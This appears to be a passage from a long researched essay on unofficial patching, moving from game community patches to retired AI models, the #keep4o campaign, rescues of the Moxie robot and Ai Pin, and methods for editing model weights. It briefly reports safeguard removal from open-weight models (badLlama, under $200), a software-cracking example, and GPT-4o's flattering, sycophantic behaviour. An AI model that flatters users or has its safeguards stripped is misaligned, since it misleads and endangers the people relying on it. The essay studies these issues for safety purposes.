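Disputes over game patches have more often been about taste. The best-known concern Arthmoor, the online name of Roger Libiez, who leads the unofficial patch for Bethesda's role-playing game *Skyrim*. The patch fixes many real bugs, and Bethesda's interview with him, *Skyrim Special Edition*, praises his "fantastic contributions". But PC Gamer's *Modding turf war erupts* (2025) describes years of complaints that some of the changes are just his preferences. One disputed change replaced the ebony ore in one mine with iron. Arthmoor maintains that this was a genuine correction and has pointed to evidence for it.

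The dispute over the mine mattered because many other mods had come to rely on the patch's fixes. Players who wanted those mods had to install the patch too, including the disputed change to iron.

People's distrust also came from a quarrel over another of Arthmoor's mods, Open Cities. He added ruined magical gates to the game's cities, and other modders published changes that removed them. Arthmoor had at least one of these changes taken down, saying it broke his mod's licence. He eventually let players switch the gates off. He told PC Gamer that a fan had asked for the gates, and that people had since invented details about the affair, such as a threat to sue Bethesda.

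In 2025, Arthmoor's team released a patch for the remaster of Bethesda's *Oblivion*, one week after the remaster came out. A post urging players to avoid the patch collected over a thousand upvotes. Its author accused Arthmoor of copying over his old *Oblivion* patch without proper testing. Arthmoor denied this and said he had removed fixes that the new game didn't need, in some cases because the studio had adopted them itself. But players did report new faults, including a crash on entering certain shops and lizard-like characters whose tails had moved to the front of their bodies. The team quickly released a fix. PC Gamer's reporter found no new problems in the updated patch but still recommended waiting, since Bethesda was actively patching the game.

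A patch can also be less dependable in the long term when one person controls it. TechRaptor's *Prominent Skyrim Modder Arthmoor Leaves Nexus Mods* reports that Arthmoor once asked Nexus Mods, the largest site for such files, to delete most of his work there because he disagreed with a new policy. Users could still get most of it from another site.

The dispute over Spahl's restored content in *Bloodlines* ended better. Players disliked, among other things, a poor-quality voice recording that the developers had probably never meant anyone to hear, according to Macgregor's *I've got even more respect for the modders restoring Bloodlines' cut content*. Rivals started a second series, the "True Patch", promising to "do nothing but fix bugs and restore broken, but intended, content", as quoted in GameBanshee's *Vampire*. According to the Vampire: The Masquerade – Bloodlines Wiki, Spahl responded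 by splitting his patch into a basic and a "plus" version.

The split let players get Spahl's bug fixes without accepting all his choices. It didn't settle what counts as a repair, since Spahl admits in his notes on Nexus Mods that even the basic version restores "a bit of content". But Macgregor writes that people now regard the patch as essential. Paradox, the publisher of the game's sequel, has even advertised a new release of the patch, according to PC Gamer's *The modders behind Vampire*.

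Fans of another Bethesda game, *Starfield*, tried to prevent these problems from the start. In PC Gamer's *Starfield community patchers are frustrated by the game's lack of mod support*, co-founder Timothy Baldridge says that one or two people controlled each earlier Bethesda patch. The *Starfield* group therefore released its patch under an open-source licence so that the community would own it, as Destructoid reported. The group also ruled out changes to the game's balance. PC Gamer's *Starfield's inevitable community patch has arrived on the scene* supports this rule, noting that players of *Morrowind*, an older Bethesda game, switched to a "Patch for Purists" because earlier patches had changed how characters' skills worked.

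All of this was sensible, but the project still stalled. By 2025 the group had not updated the patch since the previous September. PC Gamer's *Even Starfield's community patch modders are growing 'disenchanted' with the sci-fi RPG* reports that several volunteers had lost interest in the game and the group was looking for someone to take over. If nobody did, it might have to send its users to Arthmoor's rival patch.

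### The products nobody patched

These cases make unofficial patching look more successful than it is, because people write about patches that exist. Suppose that 1,000 games lose support, fans patch 30 of them, and ten of the patches become well known. If nine of those ten are good, readers will see a 90% success rate, but the owner of one of the 1,000 games has less than a 3% chance of getting a good patch. These numbers are invented, and finding the real ones would require a list of abandoned products compiled without knowing which had patches.

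Epic's page lists nine Unreal games, including one that Epic cancelled before finishing it, and links to community downloads for three of them. Fans may well have patched some of the others elsewhere. But even in a popular series with a willing company and a capable team of volunteers, most of the games don't have the kind of support that *Unreal Tournament* has.

Unofficial patching seems to depend on whether a few skilled people care about the product for a long time. *Bloodlines* sold badly, yet Spahl has worked on it for about twenty years. *Starfield* came from a famous studio but lost its volunteers within two years. Experience with similar work also helps. Baldridge said fans could modify *Starfield* only because they already knew Bethesda's older games, and even so, one of them spent over 400 hours adapting a single editing tool. The motive was different for Windows, where hardly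 anyone loved the Metafile code but a flaw in it put an enormous number of people at risk. A dull program with a few thousand users has neither devoted fans nor a large number of people at risk.

### Conditions for trust

The objection about selection is a good reason not to expect a patch for any given product. It matters less for judging what makes an existing patch trustworthy, because there are disputed and broken patches to compare with the respected ones.

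| Patch | Who checked it | Way back | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Metafile | SANS and F-Secure | Uninstall it from the Windows menu | Microsoft advised waiting |
| ZERT's first patch | ZERT's members; source code open to all | ZERT withdrew it after the official fix | Microsoft did not support third-party patches |
| *Unreal Tournament* | Volunteer testers | Restore a copy of the game folder | Epic approved it but did not test it |
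| *Bloodlines* | Players, over two decades | Delete the patch's folder | The studio had closed |
| *Skyrim* | The patch's team and players | Difficult for anyone whose other mods need it | Bethesda praised the maintainer |

The developer's approval turns out to be a poor guide to quality. Microsoft opposed a patch that independent experts had taken apart and found sound, and Epic approved patches it had never tested. Approval is still valuable for other reasons, such as access to the code. These conditions seem to matter more:

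- **A narrow fix with a stated limit.** Guilfanov disabled one command, which a reviewer could examine in a few hours. With hundreds of changes, users have to rely on a rule about what the patcher will leave alone, and on the patcher keeping to it.
- **An easy way back.** No patcher can test every combination of software, so some users will have problems. For *Bloodlines*, DSOGaming explains that removing the patch only takes deleting its folder and links. A patch that other software depends on is much harder to give up.
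- **Review by outsiders with something to lose.** SANS put five years of goodwill behind Guilfanov's patch. It also signed the exact file it had examined, without which a user could have installed something else under the same name.
- **Candour about risks.** Guilfanov and ZERT both told people to prefer the official fix once it existed, and OldUnreal warned of new bugs. A patcher who admits this much gives users a reason to believe the rest.
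- **A choice for people who disagree.** Spahl offered two versions, and the *Starfield* group let anyone copy and change its work. Either arrangement allows users to keep the repairs without accepting one person's taste.

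## What happens when an AI developer ends support, and has anyone stepped in?

Every patch described so far changed a copy of the product that the user already had. Users of a hosted model have no copy to patch, but people with open weights or an AI device have at least part of the product. Outsiders have worked on a few devices, mainly to get them running again rather than to make them safer.

### Hosted models and their shutdown dates

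Other companies' programs usually send requests to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), and the provider decides how long that access lasts. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, though it can move faster for safety or legal reasons. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, while Google publishes the earliest date on which a model might be shut down.

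AI developers now routinely retire models. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, and Google closed Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 24 September 2026 as the last day of the video model Sora 2 and lists no replacement. Users on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to release Sora 2's weights before the shutdown.

The largest shutdown came on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI closed a group of older models, including o1, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of several models, as it had announced in April. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later that OpenAI had shut the models down. The *OpenAI API models* page on endoflife.date, a community tracker, also lists them as ended, and by mid-November OpenAI had dropped them from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

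Providers don't always give the notice they promise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice instead of six, and its list includes no safety or legal reason for the shorter period.

Shutting down a model stops all the harmful answers it would have given, which no patch can guarantee. But the people who relied on it need a replacement, and there may be more of them than the providers' announcements suggest. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. AI developers announced a model's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after a median of 16. A leading model lost about 96% of its share of revenue within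 a year. But the market grew about twelvefold over that year, so the revenue of a leading model that was still on sale fell by only 8% to 39%, depending on which models count as leading.

### What happened to the applications

Kim's study is the best evidence of how shutting down a hosted model affects software built on it. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) whose descriptions mentioned a retired model or API along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned a model or service that had already shut down.

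This kind of matching is crude, so two people independently read a sample of 300 matches. Only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Some of the others only updated a list of models. These false matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so the raw figure of 72% of migrations after shutdown was too low. After correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% came after shutdown (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%). In the raw data, the median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects migrated no faster than obscure ones.

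Kim's abstract says the late migrations happened after the application had started failing, which the data only partly support. The two readers classed only 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to a live application. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% were tidying up. So about a third of all real migrations (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33) clearly repaired something that had broken. However, the study doesn't include projects whose owners never noticed the shutdown or had given up on the project.

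Longer notice seems to help, but the pattern is uneven. The percentages below are raw, before the correction for false matches.

| Retired model or service | Notice | Shut down | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | April 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | June 2026 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 days | October 2025 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | February 2026 | 98% |
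| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | March 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 days | December 2024 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 days | May 2026 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | August 2026 | 14% |

Kim fitted a model in which the odds of a late migration depend on the logarithm of the notice period. The corrected coefficient is −1.36, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. If 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds are about 8 to 1. With 120 days' notice, they would be about 3 to 1, so 76% would still be late.

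The Assistants API looks much better than that, but its 14% share of late migrations is probably too low. It closed on 26 August and Kim's data end in September, so they cover only about a month of late migrations. Across the whole study, only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If the same was true here, the final share would be nearer 38%, still far lower than for any of the short-notice retirements. Customers may also have planned ahead because they had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API.

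Most of the fixes were tiny. The typical application, which only sent the model a prompt, needed six new lines, and 93% of all migrations only changed the model's name in place. Changing the model gets the application working again quickly, but the new model may behave differently, and apparently few developers check how. Only 4.5% of the commit descriptions mentioned evaluation. If a health app's old model reliably sent suicidal users to a helpline, its replacement may no longer do so.

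Applications that used a fine-tuned model were much harder to migrate. Their median migration added 693 lines in 14 files, because a fine-tune made for the old model is useless on its replacement. Kim found only 62 such cases, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a safety patch built for a hosted model would also be useless once that model was replaced. OpenAI is also phasing out the service that lets outsiders build such patches for its models. It stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

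A shutdown can also remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. In October 2025, OpenAI retired its text-moderation models, guard models that other companies used to detect harmful text. It had given six months' notice and had a newer replacement available, but an application that treated the resulting error as "nothing harmful found" would have kept running without its filter. Kim doesn't report such a case, but 8% of the real migrations involved failures that the software had hidden. In one example, an app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

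Shutting down a model also affects researchers, who can no longer repeat experiments on it through an official service. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a hosted model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. If one of these papers found a safety fault in a model that has since been shut down, outsiders can no longer check whether the fault was real or test a repair.

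### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of one hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fought its retirement. The model launched in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

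OpenAI justified the decision partly by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Some uses also fade more slowly than others. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model on OpenRouter lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks, but took seven months to lose half its share of role-play.

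Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each, so this was a small and very committed group. A language model sorted the posts by theme, by reason for keeping GPT-4o and by demand. Among the 27,560 posts that made a clear demand:

- 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them.
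- 42% wanted access to GPT-4o.
- 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including safety mechanisms and a system that switched sensitive conversations to another model.
- 3.5% wanted long-term preservation or a way to use the model independently, for instance through open weights.

A post could make several demands. These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far tested how reliable the sorting is only for people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

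Still, the 21% weakens the hope that devoted users will become safety maintainers. OpenAI had undone an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. One OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon". Many campaigners loved something close to what these critics saw as a fault. If someone had given the campaigners the weights, some of their first patches would probably have removed restrictions.

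The users who protested GPT-4o's removal never got its weights. Their protest won six more months of access in ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself restored. Many of them wanted the version used in ChatGPT, called chatgpt-4o-latest in the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that API access to this version would end that month too. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed snapshot of it. The GPT-4o versions that stayed available in the API were older.

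Anthropic has gone a little further towards meeting the request of the 3.5% who asked for preservation. Kim notes that it has committed to keeping the weights of retired models. Keeping them leaves later repair or investigation possible, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company access, so outsiders still can't patch the models. The commitment also depends on Anthropic, or any future buyer of its assets, continuing to honour it.

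### Open weights

A developer can't shut down an open-weight model in this way. Even if it deletes the official download, people can share their copies and other companies can keep hosting the model.

AI developers usually don't promise to support a model for any particular period. Microsoft, by contrast, told Windows 10 users years ahead when free fixes would end. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and endoflife.date lists both as supported, with no end date. It is unclear what support means for open-weight models, because their developers typically respond to faults by training a new model and leave the old weights unchanged. An open-weight model may therefore effectively lose support when its successor comes out, without any announcement.

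A corrected version would also leave many copies unfixed. People compress weights to fit smaller computers and fine-tune them into new models under new names. Vicuna, for example, is a fine-tune of Meta's Llama that became popular with researchers. If Meta corrected Llama, Vicuna would not change unless somebody repeated the fine-tuning on the corrected version.

It is hard to tell how long people keep using old weights, because download counts don't show how many people use each copy or when they stop. Research papers give a rough idea. Dong and colleagues looked at the kinds of model used in papers from 2023 onwards. In 14 of the 20 countries and regions that publish most, the most common kind was still the small, freely downloadable language model of the BERT era. Google released BERT in 2018, so this family has lasted several times longer than the 16 months that a typical model spends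 on OpenRouter.

That comparison shows how long open weights can last, but not how much harm they do. BERT mostly sorts and labels text, and cannot hold a conversation about self-harm. Researchers also have reasons to use old models that ordinary users don't, such as comparing new results with earlier ones. Money seems to matter too, since countries where these older models made up a larger share of use in 2025 tended to be poorer. If the same is true of chatbots, the people still running unsupported ones will often be those who can least afford to replace them or to pay for something like 0patch.

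Outsiders often alter open-weight models, and some have published safety changes for them. Most of these changes, such as the patches by Arif and colleagues, have been research projects rather than continuing maintenance of a model its developer no longer supports. It is hard to find anyone who has maintained an abandoned model the way Werner Spahl has maintained the game Vampire: The Masquerade – Bloodlines.

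### Moxie, a robot that lost its servers

The clearest rescue of an AI product so far involved Moxie, a talking robot for children that ran largely on the servers of its maker, Embodied. The company ran out of money at the end of 2024. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that its main investor had withdrawn at the last minute and that Moxie would probably stop working within days. Its terms of service allowed it to close without notice. Repairs and customer support would end, and most customers would get no refund. The company provided a letter to help parents explain the news to their children.

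Embodied also told parents that nobody could keep Moxie running at home because its servers could not be "replicated locally". But within weeks, members of the company's team had produced OpenMoxie, a program that runs on an ordinary home computer and replaces enough of the servers' functions for the robot to work.

A Moxie could connect to OpenMoxie only if it had the latest version of the robot's software, which owners had to get from Embodied before its servers closed. Embodied told owners in its *OpenMoxie Release* to install the update immediately and said the servers would close by 30 January. An owner who was away that month, or who had put the robot in a cupboard, could miss the only easy chance to keep it working.

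People who knew the system from the inside wrote the replacement, rather than strangers reverse engineering it, and the company used its last weeks of access to make this possible. The case resembles Ubisoft handing over the source code of *Silent Hunter II* more than Spahl working alone on *Bloodlines*. An outsider who started after the servers had closed would have had a much harder job.

According to the installation instructions copied in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, the program restored the robot's daily missions, reading and exercise sessions, but not some newer activities, such as Story Maker. The owner had to install the program on a computer that stayed connected to the home network, open an OpenAI account, and pay to transcribe the child's speech and generate replies.

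The safeguards came back less completely than the activities. Parents lost the parent app, but a web page on the home computer let them set the robot's schedule and block activities. They could also write their own conversations for Moxie, which gave them more control but made them partly responsible for how a chatbot talks to their child. Embodied's staff used to have that responsibility.

Security became the owner's job as well. The instructions recommend a reasonably secure home network with a firewall. The programmer also shared a personal setup that let devices connect without a password, but admitted this was "generally a bad idea" when the service was attached to a paid account. The robot's activity records now stay on the family's computer instead of Embodied's, which some parents may prefer, but the child's words still go to OpenAI.

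The instructions don't mention any filter for what Moxie says. OpenAI's models have their own safety training, which gives the robot some protection, but that training was not designed around one particular robot for young children. OpenMoxie made the robot work again, but nobody can test whether its answers are as safe as the original's, because the original no longer exists to be asked the same questions.

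Embodied released OpenMoxie "as is", with no further support, updates or patches, and left owners to make sure they were using it legally. It directed questions to a Reddit group.

OpenMoxie will also need maintenance as the AI models it relies on are retired. According to DeSciL's copy, it uses OpenAI's Whisper to recognise speech. OpenAI plans to shut down whisper-1, the hosted version, on 26 February 2027. Unless a volunteer has changed the program by then, robots that depend on whisper-1 will stop recognising what children say. Whisper's weights are public, so someone could run the model at home instead. The models that write Moxie's replies will also be retired, and each replacement may talk to children a little differently.

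### The Humane Ai Pin

Owners of Humane's Ai Pin got no such help. The pin was a small computer worn on the chest, with a camera, a microphone and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets, and Humane gave owners ten days' notice before it switched off the servers. After that the pin could not answer questions, make calls or send messages.

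Humane left behind nothing like OpenMoxie, so hobbyists reverse-engineered the pin. It helped that the pin's software was based on Android, which many programmers already know. Projects such as PenumbraOS and OpenPin set out to run their own programs on the device and connect it to other AI models. Like the early work on *Bloodlines*, these projects aimed to make an expensive object useful again.

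A rescue may preserve some of the pin's safeguards but not others. A light on the front came on when the camera or microphone was active, and Humane said that a separate chip controlled it. Because this protection is built into the hardware, it has a fair chance of surviving a change of software. Any limits on what the assistant would say were probably on Humane's servers with the models, and would have been lost when the servers shut down. Anyone who connects a pin to a new model has to choose new limits or accept that model's own.

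## Is a model harder to reverse-engineer than a program?

A model is much harder to understand than a program. The hobbyists who took over the Ai Pin found that it ran Android, which many programmers already understand. But someone who downloads a model's weights gets billions of numbers, and nobody, including the developer, knows what most of them do. A model is also much easier to change than a program, and the main difficulty of patching one comes from that combination.

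### Instructions and weights

The comparison between weights and binaries comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network is computing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to the binary and the network's architecture to the processor that runs it. He compares the activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while handling an input, to the contents of the computer's memory.

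A machine instruction has a fixed meaning. On a PC processor, the instruction 7F means "jump if greater" in every program. A weight of 0.031 only sets how strongly one activation affects another. Olah argues that nobody can understand a weight without knowing what both activations represent, but activations often don't represent any single thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a typical neuron (one of the network's computing units) has several seemingly unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. One behaviour therefore depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to other behaviours.

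Reverse engineers don't read whole programs either. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes their aim as finding the part that matters and translating as little as possible of the rest. Yona's example is cracking Photoshop so that it no longer needs a serial number. When someone enters a wrong number, the program opens a pop-up window, which it can only do by calling a known function. The cracker sets a debugger to stop at every call to that function, enters a wrong number, and sees which code made the call.

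A model that wrongly refuses a question gives no such clue. It generates the refusal one token at a time, through the same layers as everything else it writes. Yona also points out that programs store inputs such as an image's height and width in standard ways, while it is very hard to find out how a network represents anything.

The developer has no readable version of the model to consult either. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that developers turn a training goal directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Training data is like source code in that the developer makes the product from it, but nobody can look through it for the line that causes a fault. So an outsider studying open weights is less far behind the developer than Werner Spahl was behind Troika. The developer's advantages are mainly data, money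 and records of how it trained the model.

### Does a patcher need the training data?

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, think the missing data is a serious obstacle. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training is a form of lossy compression, which permanently discards information to save space.
2. Outsiders therefore can't reliably recover the training data from the weights, just as they can't work out exactly how someone made a cake by taking it apart.
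3. Without the data, they can fine-tune the model but can't retrain it from the start, change its architecture or find out where a fault came from. If a model overuses the word "delve", they can only guess which texts taught it to.
4. So outsiders can adjust a model but not rebuild it, and may have to ask the original developer to fix deeper flaws.

For an abandoned model, there is no developer left to ask.

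The first step is clearly right. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 23.7 terabytes of text. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, roughly 1/1,700 the size of that text. Even with good compression, the model can't contain most of it.

Researchers have made some progress against the second step. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, took models whose weights they had from before and after fine-tuning (θ₀ and θ₁) and tried to find texts that would do the same job as the hidden fine-tuning data. If g(x) is the change that training on a text x would make to the old weights, they looked for a set of texts that made this sum as large as possible:

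Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Training on the chosen texts together had to move the old weights towards the new ones. For a model that sorted news articles into four topics, the researchers picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had the fine-tuned model label them. A model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared to 65% with random passages and 88% with the real data. On a task with fourteen categories, accuracy was 60% with the chosen passages, 40% with random ones and 88% with the real data.

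But the chosen texts were hardly more like the originals than random ones were. On a measure of distance between sets of texts, the chosen news passages scored 1.07 and the random ones 1.11. The method didn't recover the original data, but it found a usable substitute, which may be all a patcher needs. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of the training data came from each subject area, though it doesn't recover the texts either. Its average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, both small and old models.

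Fully open models are a good test of the third step, because their developers publish the training data. Someone who finds a fault in Olmo 3 can search that data for texts that might have caused it. But removing those texts would still mean repeating the pre-training, which volunteers can't afford. The cost of pre-training is therefore often a bigger obstacle to rebuilding a model than missing data.

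Post-training is a much smaller job than pretraining, so an organisation with a moderate budget could take the published base model, change the safety examples and run post-training again. With an ordinary open-weight model, outsiders can only add more training on top of the developer's.

Outsiders have also changed models considerably without the original data. Nobel and colleagues cite badLlama, a version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed, and say that a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. Arif and colleagues built their safety patch for LLaMA-2 without Meta's training data. So the argument holds for rebuilding a model and for tracing a fault to its origin, but it overstates the difficulty of repair. Many of the behaviours a safety patcher cares about come from post-training, and further training can change them.

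### What researchers can find inside a model

If outsiders can't learn much from the data, they can try to study the model as it runs. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly completed the sentence with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out "Texas" along the way or just memorised the answer.

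Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of which features had influenced which. In the graph, a group of features for Texas sat between those for Dallas and those for saying "Austin".

To check this in the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Programmers do something similar with a debugger when they stop a program, change a value in memory, and see whether the result changes as expected.

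The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained a small part of what the model was doing. They also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. A patcher who disabled one route to a harmful answer could easily leave another working. Anthropic's staff could do this work because they had the weights of a hosted model, but outsiders can use the same methods only on open-weight models.

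Much of the labour went into sorting features into groups by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the sorting, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step prompts about capitals. AI may therefore greatly reduce this labour, as it did for decompiling games. But in a matching decompilation, the programmer knows a function is right when every compiled byte matches the original, and there is no such check for an explanation of a model.

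### Locating a fact and editing it

Finding where a model stores something and correcting it there seems natural. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that does this for single facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains how ROME works and tests the idea behind it.

Causal tracing determined where ROME edits a model. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" lowered the probability to 0.1%. The next step was to restore the original activations in one part of the network at a time and see where this brought "Seattle" back. Averaged over many facts, restoring the early-to-middle layers had the largest effect.

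ROME changes one table of weights, W, in one of those layers. It treats the table as a memory. A list of numbers k represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives what the model retrieves about that subject. Suppose the editor wants the model to retrieve v instead. Leaving out one refinement, the new table is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit works. But the result for any other input x also changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀx / kᵀk. If that ratio is 0.2 for another landmark, that landmark gets a fifth of the change meant for the Space Needle. ROME uses statistics about many other subjects to reduce this overlap but can't eliminate it.

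Hase and colleagues applied both techniques to 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing found the fact, so tracing did not show where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Nearly all the edits succeeded in every layer they tried except the last, so tracing may have had little left to explain. But they also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because information written into one layer can override what other layers contribute.

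Later results are mixed, but none makes tracing a dependable guide:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that three ways of locating facts agreed with each other, but how well they predicted the best layers to edit depended on the model.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) did find some benefit. In Gemma 3, edits in layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0 on a demanding test of whether they carried over to related cases, against 70.9 for edits in the last three layers. They did slightly worse on a test of leaving other things alone.
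- *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for a cheap measurement that would predict whether a localised edit would correct an AI agent better than ordinary training on examples. None of the ones it tried worked.

Ordinary training (fine-tuning) edits models better than researchers had thought. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) corrected mistakes in how earlier studies had used it. The corrected version, which trains only a selected part of the model, outperformed specialised editing methods and handled 100,000 edits.

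Edits can also be shallower than they look. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes editing a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. Changing "is" to "is not" in a sentence about her mother tongue made little difference, which suggests the model had only learned to connect her name with the word "English". A safety edit could fail in the same way, by connecting a refusal with a few words instead of with the danger.

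### AI models that read and edit weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit neural network weights directly. Given the weights of a small network as text, it could name the game the network played. It also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model that tends to get stuck in loops while reasoning. Editing 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

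This is probably the closest thing yet to a small binary patch for a language model. But GPT-6 Astra found the fault by experiment, not just by reading the weights. It wrote pairs of texts with and without loops, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and tried reducing those weights until the loops stopped (Goedecke, 2026, *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*). Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have done the same.

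Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got a similar improvement, from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%, with a completely different edit. GPT-6 Astra had removed a pattern from two middle layers, while Claude changed only the output stage, making the choice of words more random and adjusting how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), another researcher then used a standard mathematical solver to find a third edit that changed far fewer weights. The one-byte bug in the imaginary game also had three possible patches, but all of them were in the same comparison, whereas the fault behind the Qwen model's loops had no single location.

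These edits removed an obstacle to something the model could already do. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on a wider range of tasks, strictly limiting how much they could run the networks and forbidding training. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 for reading weights and 0.40 for repairs. The agents mostly failed to correct a language model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities, and no agent came close to matching the repairs that ordinary training could produce.

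Some of the apparent reading is also guesswork. Kundu asked Claude what language three small text models had learned from, and it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. Ahmed (2026) found in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of animal and vehicle photos, but gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, Claude still found the group of vehicle outputs but named them according to the usual order, so the names were wrong.

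One of Kundu's results is more encouraging for safety work. In six out of six attempts, Claude identified which of two versions of a small Gemma model was sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. It did this from the weights, without running either model. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four of its attempts in the original study. Six attempts on very small models are not much evidence, but sycophancy is the kind of fault a safety patcher would want to detect.

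### Changing a model without understanding it

Outsiders can usually fix a model without reverse-engineering it, because they can train a model they don't understand. The patcher in the one-byte example couldn't work that way. The next number down from the faulty 7F is 7E, which means "jump if less or equal" and would have made the game reject all the valid weapons. Neighbouring numbers can have opposite meanings in machine code, so a patcher can't improve a program by making small changes to its bytes and checking whether it gets slightly better, and has to understand at least the part that needs changing.

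In a network, a slightly different weight normally produces a slightly different output. An algorithm can therefore calculate, for every weight at once, whether raising or lowering it would bring the model's answers closer to the desired ones. It then moves each weight a little in that direction and repeats the process:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

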